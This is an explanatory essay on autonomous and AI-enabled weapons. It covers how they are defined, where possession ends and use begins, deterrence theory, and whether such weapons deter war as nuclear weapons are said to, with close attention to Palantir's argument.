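# AI weapons: whether possession or use makes them dangerous, and whether they deter

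## What AI weapons are and how deterrence works

AI weapons use artificial intelligence to guide themselves, recognise targets or coordinate with one another. Once a person switches them on, some can choose and attack a target without any further human decision. Armies are buying them in growing numbers, and strategists disagree about how they affect the chance of war. Some expect their existence alone to prevent war, as many people believe the existence of nuclear weapons has. Others think they are dangerous only when used, and still others think that merely having them makes war more likely.

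Two rival states might each hold a stock of autonomous drones that neither has launched. Each government may hold back because it now expects heavier losses if it attacks, but it may also see a reason to attack first because it fears the other's drones. Whether the drones make the two states safer depends on what the drones can do on their own and on what stops a government from attacking in the first place.

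### Autonomous, AI-enabled and remotely piloted weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon uses nearly the same words in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (October 2026). Israel's Harpy drone, an autonomous weapon from the early 1990s, detects enemy radars, flies at them and destroys them. It doesn't need modern AI because it can find radars by the signals they emit.

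An AI-enabled weapon relies on AI for guidance, target recognition or coordination, whether or not a person approves each attack. Anduril, a US defence company, makes Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and hunt in groups. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026).

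A crew on the ground flies a remotely piloted weapon, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, over a radio link and decides when to fire. As Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains, software may help the crew navigate or identify objects, but the drone remains under human control. The categories overlap, since a remotely piloted drone with good recognition software is also AI-enabled, as are many autonomous weapons.

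Much of the interest in autonomy comes from the weaknesses of the radio link between an operator and a remotely controlled weapon. An enemy can jam the link or use its signals to locate the operator. Altmann and Sauer (2017) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that the link also delays the weapon's response to commands, which gives a weapon that needs no link an advantage over a remotely controlled one.

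### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026) that autonomy is a matter of degree, rather than the clean line these definitions suggest. They find it more useful to ask how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, which depends partly on the technology and partly on the choices of the people who use it. Without such a scale, they argue, one speaker may mean a cruise missile that can find its way without GPS while another means a machine that decides for itself whom to kill.

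Limited autonomy is also old. During the Vietnam War, American bombs steered themselves onto bridges that people had chosen. In the 1980s the Pentagon fielded the Patriot air-defence missile and the Close-In Weapon System, a gun that protects ships. Both can detect incoming threats and fire at them faster than any human could, and both plausibly meet the Pentagon's definition, which includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. An older version of the Department of Defense directive allowed such supervised weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they did not select humans as targets. The UNODA page *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the United Nations disarmament office, also lists landmines, which are older still, among the weapons with autonomous functions.

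Altmann and Sauer would call most of these defences automatic. The systems sit in a fixed place or on a ship or trailer, fire at objects such as missiles and shells, and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits. Autonomous weapons in the newer sense would operate for long periods in open and changing surroundings and attack many kinds of target, including people. The distinction is useful, but Altmann and Sauer admit that it is not always clear, because some defences already fire back at the source of an attack, which is no longer purely defensive.

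Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on how people use it. Just Security describes the Altius as a drone that could plausibly count as autonomous but that its users operate as a semi-autonomous one. On that view, a weapon is autonomous when it can select targets and its commanders let it do so. Diplomats in Geneva have leaned towards a test of capability alone. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty framework for arms that states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Their expert group's December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if an operator had set the target's parameters. The group agreed on a text in September 2026. According to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript,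 the group's chair had explained beforehand that a system's capabilities matter, regardless of what its designers intended it for.

If capability alone makes a weapon autonomous, a drone in either state's depot is already an autonomous weapon. If permission is also required, the drone becomes one only when somebody changes the rules or a setting, and the other state may not notice.

Even an agreed test leaves hard cases. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, and the formation scatters before the drones arrive. The commander chose the formation, but according to Just Security it is uncertain whether the Pentagon's rules would let the swarm hunt the tanks one by one. The chair in Geneva drew the line at the machine deciding which objects within a class to attack, and this swarm comes close to that.

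Software that only recommends targets falls outside all these categories. Horowitz and Kahn place it between the decision to fight and the use of a particular weapon. The Israeli systems Lavender and The Gospel, which reportedly rank targets for human approval, would belong there, although the Israeli military describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

### What armies field in late 2026

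The strongest public evidence of AI weapons in service is for AI that completes an attack a person has begun. In Ukraine both sides routinely use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, in which an operator designates the target and software holds the lock for the final seconds if jamming cuts the link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, a figure that comes from the ministry alone. The evidence for drones that choose their own targets is thinner. It comes largely from wreckage, as with a reported Russian strike in July, and from Ukrainian intelligence, which says Russia has fielded such a drone, the V2U. Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser now at a Washington research institute, thinks drone autonomy still falls short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser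 Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. The United States sent its Middle East command more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 uncrewed vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026), but the count doesn't show how autonomous these systems are. The US Air Force has received the first two of its new uncrewed jets and describes them as semi-autonomous. As of July, Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed offensive fully autonomous weapons, and of no official denial. In January, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, a claim nobody has independently verified. British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI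 in war* (2026).

### How deterrence works

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that the costs and risks of a course of action outweigh its benefits, as the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke defined it in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974). Deterrence therefore depends on what the opponent believes, and a weapon that the opponent has never heard of, or does not believe in, cannot deter him. Successful deterrence is hard to prove, because an opponent who does not attack may never have meant to.

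A small sum makes the parts visible. Let B be the value that a government places on what it would win by attacking, p the chance that the attack succeeds, and c the cost of the fighting. Let H be the harm that the defender could do in return, and q the chance that the defender would do it. Compared with leaving things as they are, attacking pays when

p × B > c + q × H

All of these are the attacker's own estimates. In an invented example, the prize is worth 100, the chance of success is 80 per cent and the attacker expects to lose 20 in the fighting. With no fear of retaliation, the attacker expects a net gain of 60. If the defender can do harm worth 200, the attacker expects a net loss once it puts the chance of retaliation above 30 per cent. Deterrence by punishment works this way, through the harm (H) and the chance of retaliation (q). Deterrence by denial works mainly by lowering the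 chance of success (p). If good defences push that chance below 20 per cent, the attacker expects a net loss even without any threat of retaliation.

A threat's credibility, q in the sum, is how likely the adversary thinks the state is to carry it out. A terrible threat may have little credibility if carrying it out would also ruin the state that made it. States try to raise the adversary's estimate by signalling, which means showing what they can and will do. Early in the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, President Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a "special combat duty regime", and many observers read this as a warning to NATO not to intervene. *Introduction* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026), the opening essay of a journal roundtable on new technologies and nuclear stability, describes a partial effect, in which the Biden administration more clearly defined the limits of the advanced weapons it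 would supply but kept supplying Ukraine. Ukraine responded to slower American deliveries by building more long-range weapons of its own.

This calculation assumes a calm and informed attacker, but leaders misread signals. Trinkunas and Lin worry in particular about technologies that shorten decision time or make leaders overconfident. Both effects would distort the estimates on which deterrence relies.

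### Second strikes and stability

Punishment deters only if the means of punishment would survive an attack. If an attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, q would fall towards zero, however large the arsenal. Nuclear states therefore try to secure a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being struck first, by hiding missiles in submarines and moving them around on land. When both rivals have this capability, neither can expect to escape retaliation.

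Nuclear deterrence does not rule out every war. Two states that both fear nuclear escalation may feel freer to hurt each other below that level, a possibility theorists call the stability-instability paradox. Trinkunas and Lin offer it as one interpretation of the war in Ukraine, where Russia fights and Western states arm its opponent while both sides avoid using nuclear weapons. Drones belong to that lower level of fighting, so the peace between nuclear powers does not prove that drones would prevent it.

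Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. In calm times a government compares attacking with peace, but in a crisis it may have to compare attacking with being hit first. Suppose that, on the figures above, a potential attacker puts the chance of retaliation at 50 per cent, so that it expects to lose 40 on balance by attacking. In calm times it does not attack. If it comes to believe that there is an even chance of the other side striking first, and that it would lose 100 if that happened, then it expects to lose 50 by waiting. Attacking is now the smaller loss, even though neither side's aims or weapons have changed.

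Missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a different target, created this pressure during the Cold War. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one missile in its silo. With single-warhead missiles, it must use two missiles to destroy one, so a first strike uses up more missiles than it destroys. If each missile carries ten warheads, one missile can destroy five, which carry fifty warheads between them. Each side's missiles become more dangerous to the other and more tempting to attack. Altmann and Sauer write that these missiles dramatically increased fears of a first strike, and so the pressure to launch on warning, before enemy warheads landed 10 to 30 minutes later. A faulty alarm could then have started a nuclear war. Such scares helped persuade governments to limit missile defences and to prioritise cutting multiple-warhead missiles.

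Arms-race stability concerns the years before a crisis, and exists when one side's weapons do not push the other to build more. In 1985 the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, described an unstable case in which one side's deployment leads the other to respond, and the response leads the first side to build still more. Arms-race instability and crisis instability can worsen each other. An arms race can produce weapons that give an advantage to the side that strikes first, as it did with multiple-warhead missiles. The fear of a first strike can also send both sides looking for new ways to protect their forces, which is how Altmann and Sauer explain the development of nuclear submarines. Multiple-warhead missiles caused fear and spending even though neither superpower ever fired one at the other.

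## Where possession ends and use begins

A state has to take several steps before an autonomous drone can attack a target. Engineers first develop the weapon, which includes writing and testing the software that recognises targets. The state possesses the weapon once it has working copies in stock. Deployment means placing the weapon where it could act if somebody switched it on, such as on a launcher near a border. Activation, the last step before an attack, means switching the weapon into a mode in which it may attack without a further human decision.

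Use means either attacking a target or activating a weapon that may then attack by itself. Activation counts as use because that is when people make their last decision before any attack, even though a newly activated drone has not yet harmed anyone.

### The last human decision

A rifle and an autonomous drone go through much the same steps until late in the sequence.

| Step | Rifle | Autonomous drone |
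|---|---|---|
| Development | Engineers design and test the rifle | Engineers design the drone and test its recognition software |
| Possession | The army keeps it in an armoury | The army keeps it in a depot |
| Deployment | A soldier carries it to the border | A crew puts it on a launcher within range of the border |
| Activation | No such step, since a loaded rifle does not fire by itself | An operator launches it with permission to select targets |
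| Attack | The soldier picks a target and fires | The sensors find a match and the drone strikes |
| Last human decision | The shot | The activation |

A soldier can see who is in front of him and can change his mind until he fires. With most weapons, somebody decides to attack a specific target at a chosen place and time. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, distinguishes autonomous weapons from others on that basis. An operator who activates an autonomous drone gives up those choices. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the drone's sensors then measure things like heat, shape or movement, and it strikes whatever fits a general "target profile", such as the shape and speed of a type of military vehicle.

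The ICRC concludes that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation. It argues that the laws of war require people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that they cannot hand that judgement to a machine. Nobody makes a further judgement after activation, so the judgement must come before it and the attack must start at activation. The ICRC admits that lawyers disagree about this, and about whether a weapon that can strike several times makes one attack or many. In its view, each engagement of a particular person or object is a separate attack that began at activation. It seems to follow that a drone that finds nothing makes no attack in the legal sense. Its operator has still used it, because he made the last decision needed for a killing and could not know that the drone would find nothing.

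The legal scholar Paola Gaeta argues that the user of an AI-controlled weapon always carries out the act that makes an unlawful attack a war crime, even when the weapon strikes something the user did not intend.

Seconds or hours may pass between activation and strike. A truck that carries ammunition at launch may carry refugees by the time the drone finds it. The ICRC therefore wants commanders to judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. They can do this only if they limit both tightly. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) worry that autonomy also makes people less able to understand the consequences of a decision to use force. An operator may not know how the software will classify an unfamiliar object, even if the drone meets one straight away.

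### A warhead in its silo

Some people say that states use nuclear weapons without launching them. In *Defending Deterrence*, the retired US Air Force general Chilton (2024) argues that the United States uses its nuclear weapons every day to deter attacks and reassure allies, because adversaries can see that crews are on alert around the clock. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades, made a similar point in an interview with Kingsbury (2023), *The Man Who Leaked the Pentagon Papers Is Scared*. He compared the weapons to a gun that a bank robber uses without pulling the trigger. He had been making this point since at least 1981, according to *A gun at your head* (Rai, 2013).

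Chilton meant a standing readiness that need not be aimed at anyone on a given day, while Ellsberg meant particular threats, which he said the United States had made dozens of times.

A state that keeps a missile on alert has deployed it but has not activated it, since the missile will not launch until somebody orders it to. Alerts and threats are signalling. If they counted as use, every arsenal that a rival feared would always be in use, and nobody could ask whether possession alone deters. Chilton narrows that question by arguing that the missiles deter because crews keep them ready and adversaries can see this, which takes more than owning them.

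### Landmines and sentry guns

The ICRC counts landmines as autonomous weapons, and the last human decision about a landmine can come years before it explodes. A mine in a depot is only possessed, but a soldier who buries and arms it deploys and activates it within minutes, so laying a minefield is use even if nobody ever walks into it. The CCW's protocol on mines supports this reading, because several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. Even a minefield that a government regards as a precaution along a quiet border is in use, because nobody gets a later chance to decide whether the mines explode. Many states have since banned mines that target people, and treaties differ in which of these steps they forbid.

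Whether a sentry gun is merely possessed or in use may depend on a setting. According to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), South Korea's SGR-A1, which Samsung built to guard the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, can spot a person up to two miles away by day. It can give a spoken warning, recognise that somebody has dropped a weapon and raised their hands, and fire a machine gun at up to 800 metres. Reports conflict on whether it can fire without approval. In 2007 the leader of the Samsung team said that a human, not the robot, should make the final decision to shoot. Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could make it. Samsung has denied this, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically.

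If Samsung is right, an operator has to press a button for each attack, and use begins at the shot, as with a rifle. If the other reports are right, an operator can let the gun fire by itself and watch, with a switch to stop it. Even with the stop switch, use then begins when the operator turns on that mode, because the gun will fire unless somebody intervenes. Velez-Green, who favours such guns as a deterrent, concedes that an operator would probably not foresee a mistaken first shot and could only prevent later ones. The engineers programmed the gun to treat any human in the zone as an enemy because they reasoned that no civilians could get there. The ICRC says that people supervise almost all autonomous weapons today and can stop them, though most of those weapons are aimed at missiles, radars or warships.

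Guns that guard a border in peacetime also change the order of decisions that Horowitz and Kahn describe for the Council on Foreign Relations, in which the decision to fight comes before the use of any particular weapon. Once somebody activates such a gun, it may shoot before any government has decided to start an operation.

### Weapons that wait in the air or at sea

Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area before diving on a target. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) distinguishes those that can engage targets autonomously from those that cannot. Launching a piloted one only deploys it, though very close to its target, and use begins when the operator attacks. Launching one with permission to select targets activates it, which already counts as use. A crew that launches a Harpy to hunt radars has therefore used it even if it never detects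 one. Two drones of the same model over the same valley may differ in this way, one deployed and the other in use, and the people below cannot tell which is which.

With the last-mile autonomy common in Ukraine, use still begins with the pilot's attack, since the ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it can lock on to a target that someone has already chosen.

Chinese military thinking includes a concept that Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, calls "latent warfare". Before a war, the military would send autonomous weapons to critical locations, where they would loiter until somebody activated them against the enemy's forces or infrastructure. Sacks, a captain in the US Marine Corps Reserve, draws the concept from the work of Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, and does not describe any weapon in service. Kania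 (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, cautioned that outsiders find it difficult to judge how sophisticated China's "autonomous" weapons are.

Whether deployed AI weapons are in use depends on what triggers them. If they stay inert until an officer sends an order, use begins with that order. If the officer instead sets them to attack when their sensors detect warships leaving port, they are already in use, because no further human decision is needed. The threatened state could not easily tell the two arrangements apart. Even if the weapons needed an order, that state would have very little warning, because every other step would already be complete.

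Sacks also suggests that a state could show its determination by openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation. The weapon would then attack anyone who crossed a set line, whatever its owner felt at that moment. Activating the weapon counts as use, even though the state would be trying to prevent a fight. Deterrence in this case therefore involves use, although people who argue about whether possession or use is dangerous often assume that deterrence is a matter of possession.

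### A change of software

Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy depends on software and might amount to one checkbox on an operator's screen, so a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may look identical from outside. The Dutch group PAX reached a similar conclusion in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, which covers ten weapons whose operators still approve each attack. The weapons' makers or owners could technically remove the need for approval.

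The update's effect depends on where the drones are. If they are in a depot, it changes what the state possesses, and piloted drones may become autonomous ones overnight. If they are on launchers near a border, it changes what the state has deployed. An operator who turns on autonomy while a drone is in flight activates an autonomous weapon. An inspector would count the same number of drones before and after the update, and Altmann and Sauer note that the owner could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. A state cannot acquire nuclear weapons through a software update, because it needs ores, centrifuges and other unusual equipment.

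### Three claims about possession

People who discuss the danger of weapons that nobody has activated often confuse three claims: possession is harmless without use, possession matters because it changes the chance of use, and possession does harm even if nobody ever fires.

The main argument that possession is harmless is that a stored weapon, such as a drone in a crate, kills nobody. Chilton makes a similar argument about nuclear missiles, which critics say are on a hair trigger. He compares them to a large gun in a holster with two locks. The wearer cannot fire alone and does not know the combinations, which only the president has. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Ellsberg disputed this picture. He said that officers far below the president had the authority to launch, which made it more likely that one rogue officer or a breakdown in communication would cause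 a catastrophe. His first-hand knowledge came from the early Cold War, so it does not settle how good the locks are now. But both men treat the locks as the main issue, and a stored weapon is only as harmless as the arrangements that prevent unauthorised firing.

One could still count every accidental launch as a use and say that only use does harm. The claim would then be true by definition, and it would not help a government decide whether to buy the weapon.

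A reviewer in The New York Review of Books conveyed Ellsberg's view of nuclear weapons by comparing them to a pistol in the bedside drawer of a man with wild mood swings. The pistol is there when he is afraid or in despair. On this view, possession matters because it makes use more likely. Those who say that AI weapons will prevent war by existing think possession makes use less likely. Velez-Green thinks the Korean guns make war less likely by increasing the losses an attacker would suffer. Sacks fears that replacing soldiers with machines may make leaders more willing to escalate, because they risk fewer of their own people. Altmann and Sauer add that the mere possibility of swarms attacking nuclear forces would increase distrust between nuclear states, even if the attacker had little confidence in success. These writers all think possession has effects before anybody uses the weapon, but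 they disagree about whether it increases or reduces the danger, which a definition cannot settle.

Possessing weapons may also do harm even if nobody ever fires them, most plainly because they cost money. Chilton discusses an estimate of $1 trillion for renewing and running the US nuclear arsenal, which he considers inflated. Even that sum, he calculates, would take only about 4 per cent of a $600 billion annual defence budget if spread over 40 years. He finds this affordable because he believes all other defence spending depends on nuclear deterrence. His argument is a reason to think the money is well spent, but the country still has to pay it. Small autonomous drones can be cheap, so expense may matter less for them.

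A weapon can also hurt people through coercion. Ellsberg's robber takes the bank's money without firing. Chilton similarly imagines that the United States has no nuclear weapons and Venezuela has 30 that can reach American cities, and asks which country would then give way over trade or diplomacy. He meant to show why the United States needs its own arsenal, but his example also shows how a country could lose out because of a weapon that nobody launches.

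### Adding up the harm

A simple sum makes it possible to compare a world with a weapon and a world without it. Over a given period, such as ten years,

expected harm = (chance of war × harm per war) + (chance of accident × harm per accident)

Expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, so a 10 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 100 deaths. An accident here is unintended harm that a weapon does outside a war, such as a border gun shooting a lost farmer. If an accident sets off a war, the deaths in that war belong in the first half of the sum. Altmann and Sauer describe how this might happen between two swarms in a crisis, if the control software mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and struck back.

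If possession is harmless, all four quantities should stay the same until somebody uses the weapon, whereas if possession deters, the chance of war should fall. But a lower chance of war does not guarantee less expected harm, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose two hostile states have a 10 per cent chance of going to war in the next ten years, and a war would kill 20,000 people. The expected harm is 2,000 deaths. Both states then acquire a new autonomous weapon, which cuts the chance of war to 5 per cent. If nothing else changed, the expected harm would fall to 1,000 deaths.

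But suppose wars with the new weapon are deadlier and would kill 38,000 people. With a 5 per cent chance of war, the expected deaths are 1,900. The weapon also creates a 20 per cent chance of an accident that kills 500 people, which adds another 100. The expected total is 2,000 deaths, the same as without the weapon, even though the weapon has deterred war as its supporters promised.

In this example, deadlier wars cancel nine-tenths of the gain and accidents cancel the rest. If wars were no deadlier than before, an accident would have to kill 5,000 people to cancel the gain by itself. This suggests that the severity of wars deserves at least as much attention as peacetime malfunctions.

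The weapon might also make wars less deadly. Altmann and Sauer, critics of autonomous weapons, report that some supporters hope machines without fear or stress would distinguish better between soldiers and civilians. Uncrewed weapons also keep some soldiers out of danger. If a war killed 15,000 people and the risk of accidents stayed the same, the expected harm would be 850 deaths, less than half the expected harm without the weapon.

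The sum leaves out money and coercion, and its result can depend on a chance that nobody can measure. Suppose the weapon halves the chance of war and makes wars no deadlier, but adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a nuclear war that would kill 10 million people. That adds 1,000 expected deaths, as many as deterrence prevents. If the added chance were one in a million, it would add only ten. Governments cannot reliably tell from past wars which figure is closer to the truth.

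## The argument that AI weapons deter as nuclear weapons do

People who expect AI weapons to make the world safer have to believe that the weapons lower the chance of war enough to outweigh any harm they add. The best-known people who hold this view are Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs. Palantir is an American company that sells software to armies and government agencies. In *The Technological Republic*, Karp and Zamiska (2025) write that the conditions for a durable peace often come "only from a credible threat of war".

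### Palantir's case

In an essay adapted from the book, Karp and Zamiska call for a new Manhattan Project, after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI weapons. They think the atomic age is coming to a close and expect AI to drive the decisive wars of the future, with aircraft carriers and fighter jets as accessories to software. Swarms of drones, they write, will soon be able to target and kill an enemy at a fraction of the cost of conventional weapons. They call the software behind such weapons "the deterrent of this century" and think the United States spends far too little on it. The Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, about 0.2 per cent of its proposed budget. They complain that many of the engineers best able to build the software are reluctant to work with the military.

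In April 2026, Palantir posted a 22-point summary of *The Technological Republic* on X. The post drew 32 million views within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (2026). In the summary, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Karp and Zamiska write that the age of atomic deterrence is ending and that "a new era of deterrence built on A.I. is set to begin". They also write that adversaries will build AI weapons without pausing for "theatrical debates", and that American power has made a very long peace possible.

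Palantir would profit if governments accepted Karp's argument. It took on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse surveillance images, after Google declined to renew its contract in 2018. William Hartung, who studies the arms industry and opposes Karp's programme, expects that programme to bring Palantir and similar firms billions of dollars of public money. Hartung's *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy—They’re Bloodthirsty* (2025) also quotes Karp's reply to students protesting against the war in Gaza: "The peace activists are war activists. We are the peace activists." Karp's financial interest is a good reason to check his argument, but it does not make it wrong.

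Karp and Zamiska do not set out their reasoning step by step. It seems to need four premises:

1. Nuclear weapons kept the peace between great powers because states possessed them.
2. Certain features of nuclear weapons, such as the scale of the harm they threaten, did this work.
3. AI weapons share those features.
4. Rivals will build AI weapons anyway, so a state without them invites attack.

The comparison with nuclear weapons supports the conclusion that the existence of AI weapons will prevent war. The claim about rivals supports only the conclusion that a state should own them, which could be true even if a world full of AI weapons were more dangerous than a world without any.

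### Three versions of the claim

The claim that AI weapons deter can mean that they replace nuclear deterrence, that they add a layer beneath it, or that they only deter others from using AI weapons.

Karp and Zamiska come closest to saying that AI weapons will replace nuclear weapons as the main deterrent. According to Review of Democracy's *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025), their book argues that AI-powered targeting systems, drone swarms and robots will do more than nuclear weapons to deter war between great powers. This is the hardest version of the argument to defend, because nuclear warheads will still exist when software improves, and a leader who faces both threats has far more to fear from the warheads.

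On the layered version of the argument, nuclear weapons still deter nuclear attack and invasion, while AI weapons deter smaller attacks that nobody believes would bring a nuclear response. Nuclear deterrence does seem to leave such a gap. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) compared pairs of nuclear-armed states and found that a move from an unstable nuclear balance to a stable one was associated with a 950 per cent increase in the probability of a militarised dispute, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting. An increase of that size would raise a 2 per cent annual chance of a dispute to 21 per cent. The finding fits the stability-instability paradox, but it doesn't show whether AI weapons would discourage those disputes or give states another way to conduct them.

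In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also see a role for AI weapons below the nuclear level. They think next-generation drones and some other AI-enabled weapons could give one state "subnuclear dominance", the power to subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Their main proposal, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is instead to deter states from building superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by threatening to sabotage the attempt.

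The most modest version of the argument is deterrence in kind, which means discouraging an enemy from using a weapon by threatening to respond with the same sort of weapon. A war could still break out, but both sides would fight without AI weapons, or at least without the worst of them.

### Whether nuclear weapons kept the peace

Karp and Zamiska say that nearly a century has passed without a military conflict between great powers. This is true only if read loosely, since the Second World War ended 81 years ago and American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s. But there has been no third world war, and many people credit nuclear weapons for that.

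The political scientist John Mueller disputes this. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argued that the weapons could have prevented a war between the Cold War blocs only if one would otherwise have happened. He thought that other things already discouraged such a war, including the memory of World War II. In *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018), he recalled Einstein's warning that the atom was leading mankind towards catastrophe and Churchill's prediction that safety would be "the sturdy child of terror". Both men believed that the bomb had transformed international politics, and Mueller thinks they were wrong.

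Defenders of nuclear deterrence can answer that Europeans remembered the First World War very well in 1939 and still went to war. They can add that Hitler could hope for quick victories with bearable losses, but no American or Soviet leader could once the other side had a secure nuclear second-strike capability.

Researchers have used data on wars between pairs of states to study whether nuclear weapons deter. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that war was less likely when both states had nuclear weapons and more likely when only one did. He estimated that nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller tried to reproduce the analysis and found a computational error, which had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million, according to a post published by the London School of Economics (LSE,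 2013). Their paper, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons*, reported that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs.

Their result doesn't show that nuclear weapons have no effect. Few states have ever had them and wars are rare, so a single case, such as the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999, can strongly affect the result. With so little data, a study could easily miss a moderate deterrent effect.

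The long peace since 1945 is weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it seems. Cunen (2020) accepts that there have been relatively few large wars between states since then, but notes that several researchers doubt that this is a statistically established trend. If great-power wars broke out at random, on average twice a century, the chance of having none in 80 years would still be about one in five. Hartung thinks that the world has avoided nuclear war through luck as much as design.

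Karp and Zamiska themselves write that it would be unreasonable to give a single weapon all the credit for the peace. They give some of it to American military supremacy, which changes the argument more than they acknowledge. Deterrence between the superpowers was mutual, because each could destroy the other. Karp and Zamiska instead want the United States and its allies to keep exclusive control of the most sophisticated battlefield AI, so that only one side can deter the other. Research on pairs of states offers little support for this. Rauchhaus found that war was more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller found that such pairs were no more likely to go to war but had more low-level conflict, apparently because states widen their ambitions after they acquire the bomb.

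It is also doubtful that possession alone made nuclear weapons a deterrent. The United States had already dropped two of them on Japanese cities, so their effects were known. The historian Francis Gavin, whose essay Trinkunas and Lin introduce in their roundtable, also notes that the United States never truly accepted that its adversaries' weapons should deter it, and that its war plans reflected an ambition to make a nuclear war winnable.

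### How AI weapons differ from nuclear weapons

Karp and Zamiska recall Alfred Nobel's hope that his invention, dynamite, would end wars. It did not, so a weapon needs more than the power to frighten people if it is to deter war. If nuclear weapons have deterred war, they must have features that dynamite lacked, and AI weapons would need those features too.

Some comparisons between AI and nuclear technology don't depend on the two being alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy and is harder to detect. Hatz answers that the comparison can still provide useful concepts and help governments avoid policies that would fail for AI. Karp and Zamiska, however, expect AI weapons to have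 the same effect as nuclear weapons, so the differences matter a great deal to their argument.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI weapons, such as drone swarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | One warhead can wreck a city at once | Varies with numbers, weather and defences |
| Defences | Very few | Many, of uncertain quality |
| Survival of a first strike | Good for submarines and mobile missiles | Easy to scatter, but exposed to cyberattack |
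| Visibility | Tests and missile silos are hard to hide | Software is hard to see from outside |
| Attribution | Sensors can usually trace a missile launch | Often depends on wreckage |
| Cost of entry | Very high | Low for simple drones |
| Use in war since 1945 | None | Regular |

Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant who specialises in drone swarms and weapons of mass destruction, examined several of these features in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies. By a swarm he means drones that communicate and adjust to one another, rather than drones that people steer separately. He concludes that swarms could kill large numbers of people but are "likely to be a poor strategic deterrent", mainly because they are less reliable than nuclear weapons. A nuclear warhead that reaches its target does massive damage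 immediately, whereas a swarm can lose its way in bad weather, and the enemy has many ways to stop it.

Drone swarms can be used on a smaller scale than nuclear weapons, which may help them deter. Kallenborn notes that a state could send a handful of drones to show hostile intent or hundreds of thousands against a city, which would give it more control over escalation. A threat to destroy an invader's tanks is also easier to believe than a threat to destroy a city over a border village.

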